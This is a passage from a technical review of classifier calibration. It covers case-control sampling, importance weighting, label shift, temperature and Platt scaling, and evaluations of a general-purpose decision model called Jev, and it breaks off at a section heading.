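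The discarded cases matter little partly because an observation's contribution to the precision of the weights is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is its probability of being positive. This quantity is 0.002 for a pair with a war probability of 0.002 and 0.09 for a pair with a probability of 0.10, about 45 times as much. A reasonably good model gives higher probabilities to the pairs that did go to war, so those pairs add more precision. The benefit of adding negatives also shrinks quickly. When a feature has little effect, the variance of its weight is roughly proportional to 1/(number of positives) + 1/(number of negatives). With 1,000 positives, going from 1,000 negatives to 5,000 cuts the variance by 40%, and going on to 300,000 cuts the remainder by only 16%. King and Zeng suggest stopping at two to five negatives per positive. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*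 (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It finds that the information in such data grows with the number of rare cases, and that discarding many negatives may lose no precision.

Machine learning practitioners also rebalance because a learner that minimizes overall error can ignore a rare class and still score well. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes the mammography data that motivated SMOTE, a remedy cited by more than 34,000 works. A decision tree was about 97% accurate on these data, while predicting the majority class every time was 97.68% accurate. SMOTE creates artificial examples of the rare class at random points on the line between a real example and one of its nearest neighbours.

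But a learner that outputs probabilities usually doesn't need resampling, since the user can lower the threshold. Intharah and colleagues report that in independent studies the gains from SMOTE shrink once researchers use strong learners and tune the threshold, and that resampling damages calibration. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, cites simulations in which logistic regression greatly overestimated the probability of the rare outcome after oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE. Correcting the model's constant should remove most of the error after random oversampling or undersampling. After SMOTE the correction is only approximate, because the artificial cases change the distribution of the rare class's features.

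The case-control result can fail in two ways. First, the sample may be selected on features without anyone noticing. King and Zeng give the example of a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans. The patients are also people who seek medical care and find the right specialist, so the two samples differ in more than the disease, and correcting the constant won't fix that. Second, the model may have the wrong form. *Surprise sampling* (2020) notes that case-control sampling then doesn't lead to the weights that the full population would give, however large the sample.

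### Importance weighting

A developer whose model is too simple for the data can still compensate for a skewed mix by counting some examples more than others. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its probability in deployment, q(x), to its probability in training, p(x). The average then comes out as if the examples came from the deployment population:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,f(x)\right] = \int f(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{q}[f(x)]$$

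In the balanced clinic sample, nearby patients get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and distant patients 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The classifier that can't tell them apart now learns a probability of 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is right for the clinic. Weighting doesn't change the probabilities learned by the classifier that uses addresses, because every patient in a group has the same weight and the weights cancel.

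Weighting increases variance. *FOSSIL* (2025) gives the usual measure of this increase, the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With the weights above, 1,000 patients have an effective sample size of 610. This falls to 123 if only 10% of the sample lives nearby, and to 12 if only 1% does, because ten people then carry 90% of the total weight.

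Developers rarely know the weights. Zadrozny suggested estimating them by training a second classifier to predict which cases entered the sample, which needs unlabelled cases from the whole population but no extra labels. This is hard with many features, and much of the effort is wasted on features unrelated to the label. For example, a company might receive a larger share of its email at night than the training sample contains. Even if the hour has nothing to do with spam, the weights will vary with it and add noise. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, avoid some of these problems by first learning a short summary of each input that keeps what matters for the label, and then estimating the weights from the summaries. This method had the highest average accuracy across six datasets in their comparison of four variants. If the summary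 drops something relevant, however, the relation between summary and label may differ between the training sample and the whole population.

### Why the weights fade in large networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights can lose their effect as training continues. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, with 5,000 training images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. Removing images from one class, however, did change the predictions.

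This happens because a large network can learn to label every training example correctly, after which it can reduce the log loss only by making its scores more extreme. An example that is on the right side by a margin z then adds about e^(−z) to the loss. Multiplying this by 256 is the same as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. As training continues and the margins grow without limit, that fixed reduction matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this effect theoretically. For a linear classifier, training converges to the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, which depends on where the examples are, not on their weights.

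Whether importance weights keep their effect depends on the loss function as well as the number of parameters. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced the exponential tail of the loss with one that falls like 1/z, where z is the margin. A weight of 256 then acts like dividing the margin by 256, and this effect doesn't fade as margins grow. In their experiments, the new loss beat the weighted log loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. Byrd and Lipton had already found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restores part of the effect, but the strength of the correction then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is an unrelated setting.

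Weights still matter if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of two others. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but needed until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. This limits how far Byrd and Lipton's result applies in practice, because their BERT models needed more than 100 passes through the data before the effect of extreme weights settled, and practitioners usually stop after three or four.

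Developers of language models still weight their training data. *DataFlex* (2026), a paper on software for this purpose, cites work reporting that giving more weight to examples with a high loss speeds up training and improves performance. The influence of the weights probably fades less in these models, since they are typically trained on most of their text only a few times and don't fit it perfectly. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) warns that badly chosen weights can make training unstable.

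These experiments suggest that flexibility can make a model's probabilities worse. A network that fits every training example perfectly gives each one a probability close to 0 or 1, even where only 70% of similar cases are positive. Covariate shift is harmless for a flexible model only if the developer also keeps it from memorizing the sample, through enough data, early stopping or regularization.

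### Where the conditions fail

If the sample contains no cases of some kind, the classifier can only extrapolate to them, as with LendingClub's applicants below the minimum credit score. Weighting can't help, because the ratio q(x)/p(x) divides by zero for those cases.

Several incomplete samples can sometimes fill each other's gaps. *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (Laforgue and Clémençon, 2019) proves that a developer can combine biased samples and learn at the same order of speed as from an unbiased one. Together, the samples must cover the whole population and overlap enough to link them all. The developer must also know, up to a constant, how likely each kind of case was to enter each sample. This last requirement is the hardest to meet, but Laforgue and Clémençon argue that no method can offer statistical guarantees without some understanding of how the bias arose.

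The relation between input and label can also change. If a new bus line cuts the share of missed appointments among distant patients from 60% to 30%, the old records of those patients still reflect the 60% rate. Weighting changes how much each group counts, but not the rate recorded within it. A more flexible model would only learn the old rate more exactly. Label shift also changes the relation between input and label, which is why the spam filter predicted 0.90 when the correct probability was 0.32, but a formula can correct for it. When the change doesn't follow such a regular pattern, only new labelled cases help.

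Finally, a sample can cover rare cases too thinly. King and Zeng showed that logistic regression then tends to give rare events probabilities that are too low, even with thousands of observations. In a simple special case, the constant is off by about

$$\frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\,\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}$$

where π̄ is the average probability of the event. When events are rare, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events, so the total size of the sample drops out. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, makes the same point with examples: 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem, while 2,000 events in 100,000 are fine, though the rate is 2% in both.

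If a random sample of 10,000 emails contains only two fake invoices, the constant will be about 0.25 too low, which makes the probabilities about 22% too low. Chance causes a larger error, since with two events the estimated odds are typically off by a factor of about two in either direction. A developer who instead collects 500 fake invoices can learn the weights from those, then correct the constant using company records that show one email in 5,000 is a fake invoice. For a label this rare, the unrepresentative sample is better, provided the 500 are a fair draw from the fake invoices the company receives.

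## How far off are trained classifiers when the data change, and can they be repaired?

The examples so far mostly used invented numbers. To find out how large the errors are in practice, researchers train a classifier on data from one source and measure its calibration on data from another.

### A changed base rate

*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for faults in the electric motors that move a rocket engine's valves. The detector gives the probability of a fault for each tenth of a second of sensor readings. All the data came from a simulator. Faulty cases made up 75% of the development data but about 15% of the final test data. The detector's ECE was 0.04 on test cases from the development data and 0.44 on the final test data.

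The figure of 0.44 was nearly the same with five bins as with twenty, which suggests that the probabilities were too high across the whole scale. If so, the detector gave an average fault probability of nearly 0.6 when the correct average was about 0.15. Its decisions worsened much less, with accuracy falling from 83% to 80% and false alarms rising from 3% to 6% of healthy runs. Anyone monitoring only accuracy would have noticed little change.

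Basora and colleagues had also recalibrated the detector with two standard methods, using labelled cases from the development data. These versions still had ECEs of 0.41 and 0.40 on the final data. This was expected because the recalibration cases had the same 75% fault rate as the training data. When the researchers dropped the longest type of valve movement from the final data, the fault rate returned to 75% and the miscalibration disappeared. This suggests that the base rate was the cause, although dropping a type of movement also changes the mix of inputs.

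According to the label-shift formula, an output of 0.94 from this detector means a 50% chance of a fault at the new fault rate, but the detector counted anything above 0.75 as evidence of a fault. Raising that threshold to 0.92 cut false alarms from 21 to 1 but increased the share of missed faults from about 30% to 40%. Basora and colleagues doubt that they could estimate the fault rate in real use well enough to apply such corrections.

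*New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a Dutch model for adults in primary care. The researchers tested it on 440 patients from a teaching hospital. It ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its probabilities summed to only about 109 sepsis cases, when 163 patients had sepsis. A simplified version had an AUROC of 0.80 and underestimated the number of cases by a similar factor. Some of the gap may come from the definition of sepsis, because this hospital's data used an older definition than the data from a second validation site. At that second site, an academic medical centre with 1,340 patients, the AUROC was only 0.70.

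Hospitals often lack even this much evidence. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, fewer than half of the studies of such models for sepsis patients in intensive care reported any test on outside data. Ranking ability also varies between sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for one widely used commercial model. It advises each institution to run its own test.

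### Overconfidence on familiar data

A classifier can be miscalibrated even when its training data are representative. Neural networks are often overconfident on new cases from the same source as their training data, giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1. One cause is that training pushes networks that fit their training examples perfectly towards extreme scores.

Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, measured this on posts from the website Reddit. They fine-tuned twelve language models of the BERT type to sort posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation, with labels taken mostly from the forum where a post appeared. To measure and correct the overconfidence they used temperature scaling, the simplest common repair. It works as follows:

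1. Run the finished model on labelled cases that it did not train on, and keep the sums s_j that it computes for each label before the softmax.
2. Divide all the sums by one number T, the temperature, and apply the softmax to the results.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on these cases, and use it for all later ones.

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. Neither changes the order of the labels for any case, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling assumes that the model is overconfident, or underconfident, to the same degree everywhere.

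All twelve models needed temperatures between 1.32 and 1.52. In a task with two labels, that would lower a probability of 0.90 to between 0.81 and 0.84. After scaling, every model had an ECE below 0.011 on test posts from the same corpus. The temperatures may partly compensate for changed base rates as well as overconfidence, because Boulila and colleagues gave the four labels equal total weight in training, while 85% of the test posts were about suicidal ideation.

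Overconfidence on familiar data is common but not universal. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, note that published studies conflict, with some finding neural networks badly calibrated and others reasonably good. In most such studies nobody knows the true probabilities, so they generated their own data. Their points lie on a plane, and the probability of each label depends on the distance from the centre. They tested six methods, four of them based on neural networks, with 250 to 10,000 training points. All six were reasonably well calibrated where training points were plentiful, and they improved with more data.

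Calibration error also depends on the learning method. On data with an unchanged fault rate, Basora and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.34 for naive Bayes and 0.02 for a small decision tree trained on the same features.

Overconfidence and a wrong base rate need different remedies, and a user can often tell them apart by the direction of the errors. Overconfidence makes a yes/no classifier's high probabilities too high and its low ones too low, while a wrong base rate shifts them all in the same direction, as in the rocket engine example. More data from the same source, or recalibration on such data, can fix overconfidence but not a wrong base rate.

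### The same models on outside posts

Boulila and colleagues then tested their models, without further training, on a separately collected set of Reddit posts about depression or suicidal ideation. They removed posts that nearly duplicated their own data, which left 1,808, and split these so that no author appeared in both halves. They fitted a temperature on 892 posts and tested it on the other 916.

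The main result is for a combined model that averages the probabilities of three of the twelve models. Its ECE on the outside posts was 0.066, and the new temperature of 1.5 reduced it to 0.033. The individual models had ECEs between 0.070 and 0.105 and needed temperatures of about 1.8 to 2.4. The repair of the combined model may be almost complete, because with 916 posts and 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence varied evenly between 0.5 and 1 would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance.

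On the original corpus the combined model had needed the opposite correction because it was slightly underconfident. A temperature of 0.886 reduced its ECE from 0.0063 to 0.0033. The underconfidence came from averaging, which pulls the probability toward the middle when the three models disagree, sometimes further than the evidence warrants. On the outside posts the models were wrong more often, and their confidence did not fall enough to match. Reusing the old temperature would have made probabilities that were already too extreme even more extreme. Boulila and colleagues conclude that only the procedure transfers to new data, and recommend refitting the temperature on a small labelled sample from each new source.

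### Which choices hold up across image tasks?

Labelled cases from the new source are not always available in advance. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared methods that don't need them. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested each model on images like its training images and on images that differed in realistic ways. The differing images included mammograms from other scanners, eye photographs from other countries, tissue slides from hospitals with different staining, and wildlife photographs from new places.

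The researchers first compared training methods. Label smoothing replaces the certain training label with a slightly uncertain one, such as 0.975 and 0.025 instead of 1 and 0. Entropy regularisation adds a penalty for confident outputs. Without recalibration, using both gave the lowest ECE on changed images in seven of the eight tasks. This combination halved the ECE in two object-recognition tasks. After recalibration, however, none of the training methods consistently beat the ordinary log loss.

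A model's starting point mattered more. Models trained on the task starting from a large pretrained network, such as the image-text model CLIP, were consistently better calibrated on changed images than models trained from scratch. An additional experiment showed that the benefit came from the pretraining, not from the size of the networks. The networks' developers had not collected the pretraining images to match any of the eight tasks, so this is evidence that broad training data can help calibration without being representative.

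In the best repair for single models, Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the labelled images on which they fitted the temperature, about one texture for every ten images. A texture belongs to none of the task's categories, so they gave it the same probability for every label. This improved calibration on changed images in all eight tasks, even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for changing data.

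The likely reason is that a higher temperature lowers the loss on images with no right answer. But it also makes the model less confident on ordinary images, and in several tasks calibration on images like the training images got worse. A single temperature can't be right for both. Using the textures therefore makes sense if the data are expected to change, but it can worsen calibration if they don't.

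Averaging three models improved calibration on changed images whichever repair was used, and calibration was best when each model was temperature-scaled before averaging. But adding textures often made the averaged models' calibration worse on both changed and unchanged images. Averaging already lowers confidence, so the textures may have pushed it too low.

### Where the training data run out

A test on changed images averages over many cases, so it can hide large errors on rare ones. Grefsrud and colleagues looked separately at the sparse outer regions of their synthetic data. In one of their two datasets, the neural networks gave one label too low a probability in these regions and then, further out, too high a probability. In the other, the networks' probabilities matched the true frequencies almost perfectly, apparently because the true probability happened to follow the direction in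 which the networks extrapolate.

The two other methods, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, are statistical models that tend to predict probabilities near 0.5 where they have little data. These predictions were also miscalibrated, since the true probabilities in these regions were further from 0.5. Overall calibration scores barely reflected any of this miscalibration because so few test points lie there.

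Much further out, where there were no training points, most of the networks gave a probability of almost 1, with almost no reported uncertainty. Networks built from ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, become straight-line functions far from their data. Their sums keep growing with distance, and the softmax turns large differences between sums into probabilities near 1. When the researchers gave two labels identical distributions, so that 0.5 was right everywhere, three of the four kinds of network gave probabilities far from the data that varied widely with the network's settings and with the direction from the centre.

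Recalibration can't determine the right probability in a region with no data, because there is no observed frequency to match. Suppose the training data contain one case of some kind, and it was positive. The observed frequency is 100%, but someone who started by considering all rates equally likely would put the probability that the next case is positive at 2/3. Grefsrud and colleagues point out that an estimate can't both match observed frequencies without bias and lean towards 0.5 where data are scarce. Their study covers only three small synthetic datasets, but the straight-line behaviour is a mathematical property of such networks.

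### Platt scaling

Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number. Platt scaling has two. Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, give the usual form, in which s is the classifier's score:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As+B)}}$$

A user runs the classifier on labelled cases and fits A and B to the scores by minimizing the log loss, as in logistic regression with one feature. If s is the log odds, the formula includes the other repairs as special cases. Temperature scaling in a yes/no task sets A = 1/T and B = 0. The label-shift correction sets A = 1 and B to the log of the ratio of base-rate odds, which was −2.94 for the spam filter.

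Temperature scaling can't repair a base-rate error in a yes/no task. It moves probabilities towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so no temperature can turn the spam filter's 0.90 into the correct 0.32. Platt scaling can make this correction if it is fitted to labelled cases from the deployment population. Basora and colleagues fitted it to cases with the old fault rate, which is why it helped them so little.

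Platt scaling assumes that the true log-odds are a straight-line function of the score. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score means a higher probability, so it is sensitive to chance variation in small samples. For the rocket detector on development data, isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.042 to 0.033 but raised the largest gap in any bin from 0.33 to 0.57.

If 5% of a company's emails are spam and it labels a random sample of 400, it will find about 20 spam emails. Chance alone typically puts the estimated base-rate odds off by about 23%. That error is small compared with the factor of 19 in the spam example, so even a modest labelled sample is worth having when the base rate has changed a lot.

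### Estimating new base rates without labels

Labels are often expensive, while unlabelled cases arrive by themselves. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, reviews ways of estimating new base rates from unlabelled cases alone. One is black-box shift estimation, which rests on the same calculation from known error rates that Vucetic and Obradovic used. Another, which Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002, is an expectation-maximization procedure that adjusts the probabilities and the base rate in turn:

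1. Start with the training base rate and the classifier's own probabilities for the unlabelled cases.
2. Average the probabilities to get a new estimate of the base rate.
3. Use the label-shift formula to convert the classifier's original probabilities to that base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a spam filter was trained on equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails and relies on one feature, which occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. It gives an email with the feature a spam probability of 0.89 and any other email 0.18. At a company where 5% of mail is spam, 13.5% of emails have the feature, so the filter's average output is 0.28, below the training rate of 0.50. Converting the outputs to a base rate of 0.28 lowers their average to 0.17. Repeating the conversion with each new average as the base rate gives 0.12, then 0.10, and after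 many more rounds the average settles at 0.05, the company's actual spam rate. An email with the feature then gets the correct probability, 0.30, without any labelled emails from the company.

The procedure assumes label shift and fails badly under covariate shift. The clinic's classifier, trained on equal numbers of nearby and distant patients, correctly gives nearby patients a 0.20 probability of missing an appointment and distant patients 0.60. At the clinic, where 90% of patients live nearby, these probabilities average 0.24, which is the correct share of missed appointments. But the procedure then adjusts the probabilities, and its estimate of the share falls to 0.14, then 0.08, and eventually towards zero. The calculation from error rates gives a share of −56%, which is impossible, so the user can at least see that something is wrong.

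Moreo notes that simply averaging calibrated probabilities is accurate under covariate shift, where the iterated procedure fails, and biased under label shift, where the iterated procedure works. To choose between them, the user again has to know how the data arose. The iterated procedure also requires the training base rate, as the label-shift formula does, and probabilities calibrated on the training population. An overconfident network therefore first needs temperature scaling on data from its original source.

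### When recalibration makes things worse

Recalibration can also do harm when the data have not changed. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) applied five recalibration methods to 21 kinds of classifier on yes/no tasks with tabular data. In each task, the training, recalibration and test cases came from the same source.

| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of cases improved |
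|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |

Beta calibration fits a more flexible curve than Platt scaling, and Venn–Abers combines two isotonic regressions for each new case. Platt scaling helped about as often as it hurt, but its average improvement was almost 10% because it greatly improved some badly calibrated models. Isotonic regression slightly raised the log loss on average, though it lowered the Brier score. Pearsonify, the fifth method, made the log loss much worse.

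The strongest models had the least to gain from recalibration. Three of the four best by log loss, TabICL (a network pretrained on tables), CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine (both based on decision trees), seldom improved, and CatBoost generally got worse. The fourth, TabPFN, also a pretrained network, ranked higher after beta calibration. Basora and colleagues likewise found that Platt scaling raised their decision tree's ECE from 0.02 to 0.055, although it lowered that of naive Bayes from 0.34 to 0.06. Recalibrating with a curve of fixed shape can distort probabilities that were already correct, and it adds random error from the sample used to fit the curve.

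Part of the harm may come from using training data to fit the recalibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug held back some training cases to fit each repair, so the repaired models had learned from fewer cases than the originals, and the comparison can't separate the effect of recalibration from the effect of the smaller training set. Someone who recalibrates a finished classifier with newly labelled cases doesn't lose any training data, but still needs other labelled cases from the same population to check whether the log loss or Brier score improved. ECE alone is a poor measure of improvement, since in the same comparison a model that gave every case the base rate ranked first on a closely related measure.

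## Can one general-purpose classifier be calibrated for users whose data it has never seen?

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling usually correct the probabilities of a classifier trained for one task. Jev's users all share one model, which TypeSafe AI trained without their data, and Molas argues that its probabilities therefore can't be calibrated for all of them. Jev gives every company the same probability for the same input and question, apart from small variation between calls. Two companies can define spam the same way but receive different shares of it, so a probability that fits one company's mail won't fit the other's. Molas sees this as the downside of Jev's main advantage, since a model that needs no examples from a company can't learn how often each label occurs there.

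In the spam example, an email with the telltale combination of features should get a spam probability of 0.90 at a company where half the mail is spam and 0.32 at one where 5% is. Any single number Jev returned would be wrong by at least about 0.29 for at least one of the two companies.

A model can still be calibrated for the two companies' combined email. If each receives 10,000 emails, 640 of the 20,000 have these features and 495 of those are spam, so a model trained on the pooled mail would give them a spam probability of 0.77. That is correct for the pool, but 0.13 too low for the company where half the mail is spam and 0.45 too high for the one where 5% is. TypeSafe's probabilities could therefore be calibrated on its own evaluation data, but not for a particular customer. Nobody can properly check its promise of calibrated probabilities until TypeSafe says which population the promise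 covers.

### How often does the conflict matter?

The size of the conflict depends on how strongly the text indicates one label. The table gives the right probability at three companies for emails that are increasingly typical of spam.

| How many times likelier the email is under spam | 50% of mail is spam | 20% is | 5% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
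| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 0.998 |

The correct spam probability for the same email differs most between the companies with 50% and 5% spam, by 0.63, when the email is about 4.4 times likelier under spam. The difference nearly vanishes when the email is 10,000 times likelier. So Molas's argument is correct, but it matters little for tasks in which the text leaves almost no doubt in nearly every case. Language identification is one such task, because the share of a company's mail in Portuguese barely affects the probability that a clearly Portuguese sentence is Portuguese. When Deußer and colleagues had Jev identify which of 20 languages a text was in, it was right 99.6% of the time and its ECE was 0.003.

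The odds still differ by a factor of 19 in every row, which matters to a company that handles millions of emails and deletes the worst ones unread. In the last row, about one such email in 10,000 is legitimate at the company with more spam, and one in 530 at the company with less. Jev's output can't express this difference. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release, reports that its probabilities come in steps of 0.01, from 0.01 to 1.00, so the two companies' spam probabilities, 0.9999 and 0.998, both round to 1.00. A label that occurs once in 5,000 emails can't get a probability below 0.01, which is fifty times its base rate.

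The argument also applies only when users differ in something that affects the label and that neither the input nor the question contains. Two clinics that differ only in how many of their patients live far away can share a classifier that uses the address. Companies that disagree about what counts as spam can write their definitions into the question, so they no longer send the classifier the same text.

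### Stating the base rate in the input

A company could also state in the input that 5% of its mail is spam. A model that used this information correctly would in effect apply the label-shift correction and lower a probability of 0.90 to 0.32.

Language models tend to adjust, but by the wrong amount. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured how much they changed their judgements of whether an AI wrote a text when the prompt stated the share of AI texts. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, models made between 6% and 51% of the change that Bayes' rule implies. In the spam example, that would lower 0.90 to between 0.88 and 0.67, still far above the 0.32 that Bayes' rule gives. Post-training made five of six model families adjust too much instead, by a factor that depended on the model and on the wording of the sentence stating the share.

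The models without post-training shifted nearly every text's log-odds by the same amount, which is the form the label-shift correction requires. A user who measured that amount on one task could therefore compensate for the shortfall, at least until the wording changed.

Telling a model the base rate can also harm its ranking. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses in the test set were true, and the models' probabilities were generally too low. Telling the models to start from a prior of 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

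Jev can give wrong probabilities even for simple random events. Molas points to social media posts in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads, and calls this worse than a shift in the data because the correct probability is in the prompt. *Bongard* (2026), which presents a competing decision model, found a smaller error of the same kind. Jev gave heads 0.80, while Bongard gave each side 0.500. Across 18 questions about coins, dice, card suits and tie-breaks, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split (0 means an exact match) was 0.769 for Jev and 0.0009 for Bongard.

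*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this more systematically. In 100 of its items, the input gave the shares of four labels and no other evidence, so the right probability for each label was its share. Jev picked the most common label all 100 times, but gave it an average probability of 0.89 when the label's average share was 0.36. Qwen3.8-27B, writing its probabilities as text without reasoning, was off by less than 3 percentage points on the most common label, so the items are not hard to read.

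In another 100 items, the input also stated how likely a clue was under each label and whether the clue had appeared. These items come closest to a company stating its base rate and then submitting an email. Jev chose the most probable label in 67 of them, compared with 46 for Qwen without reasoning, but Jev's probability for that label was off by 28 points on average, compared with 12 for Qwen. When Qwen reasoned first, it chose correctly every time and was off by less than one point. A real email is harder because the model has to judge for itself how much more likely its contents would be if it were spam than if it weren't. Neither Duan and colleagues nor the other groups gave Jev a real company's base rate and compared the results with labelled mail.

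The failure to report a stated probability seems to come from training, not from a limit on what such models can do. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on 24 families of distributions to draw random numbers from the distribution described in the prompt. On 12 other families, the gap between the models' numbers and the requested distribution shrank by a median factor of two to four. Some models got worse at arithmetic as a result. Because the models were generating numbers, not classifying text, the experiment shows only that this kind of skill can carry over to cases outside the training data.

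### The type of question changes the probability

The fair-coin results came from asking Jev to choose between options. Its yes/no answers (the Noul type) follow stated probabilities much more closely. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, wrote 92 problems in which the exact probability of an event follows from the input, either directly or through calculations such as Bayes' rule, and presented them in several formats, for example as prose, tables and counts. This produced 365 items. Porcedda put each of them to Jev ten times in each of three ways and averaged the answers:

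| Question type | Average distance from the true probability |
|---|---|
| Noul: is the event true? | 0.08 |
| Score: how true is it, on ten levels? | 0.11 |
| Choice: true or false? | 0.24 |

When the true probability was 0.5 or more, the Choice answers tended to be very high. Porcedda suggests that Jev reserves some probability for "uncertain", and that the Choice type discards it and rescales the rest. A curve based on this idea turns a true probability of 0.50 into about 0.76. Correcting the answers by reversing the curve halved their average error to 0.12, but Porcedda had fitted the curve to the same dataset. The explanation is a guess about a closed model, but even if it is wrong, users who need the probability itself should ask a yes/no question.

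Yes/no questions have problems too. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, showed this without knowing any right answers. They took 160 items, each with exactly one of three labels, and asked Jev separately whether each label applied. Since one label in three is correct, calibrated probabilities must average 1/3. Jev's averaged 0.380, so the three probabilities for an item added up to 1.14 on average. For the same label and item, the yes/no probability and the Choice probability differed by 0.09. TypeSafe says it doesn't guarantee agreement between separate questions. Qwen was much less consistent on a related check. When Li and colleagues read its probabilities for a statement and its negation from the model's next-token probabilities, the sum differed from 1 by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.06 for Jev.

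### What TypeSafe says its training does

TypeSafe calls its method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and is adjusted towards those that score well. According to Almeida, chat models learn from human preference or from results that a program can verify, such as a correct proof, while Jev learns to give "answers with epistemically honest probabilities on System One tasks". System One tasks are quick judgements that need no chain of reasoning.

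AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a written version of a talk Almeida gave before the launch, gives the reasoning behind this. People rating answers can easily spot expressed doubt and mark it down, so training on their ratings rewards a model for sounding sure. Almeida said the company's approach was not a form of training on verifiable results, but did not describe the algorithm. TypeSafe's documentation calls the probabilities "optimized against outcomes", according to *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study that used Jev to code police crash reports. Tang and Zheng confirm that the company has not published the reward.

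Igoe and colleagues do publish theirs, and it shows how such training can work. Their model states a probability p for a hypothesis, and then receives the reward

$$r = 1 - (p - \theta)^2$$

where θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. This is the Brier penalty subtracted from 1, so the model does best by stating the frequencies in its training data, as an ordinary classifier does. If the reward depended only on whether the model picked the right answer, a model judging hypotheses that are true 70% of the time would gain nothing by stating 0.7 instead of 1.0.

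If TypeSafe's method works along these lines, it should make Jev calibrated on the mix of tasks TypeSafe trained it on. As Molas argues, that is no reason to expect the right probabilities for a company whose base rate differs from the one in that mix. Such a reward can remove overconfidence caused by other training methods, but it can't teach a model a frequency that isn't in the training data.

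Almeida's announcement also explains the claim in weaker terms: "Calibrated: higher confidence means higher accuracy." That describes discrimination, which a classifier can have even if its probabilities are badly wrong. The evidence supports this weaker claim well. When Deußer and colleagues kept only the most confident half of Jev's answers, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on banking requests with 77 possible intents, and from 58.5% to 73.3% on tweets sorted by emotion. Jev's confidence values were less reliable on a sample of 1,232 messages from the same banking dataset, where only 44% of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right (Islam 2026, *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*).

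### A test on 37 datasets

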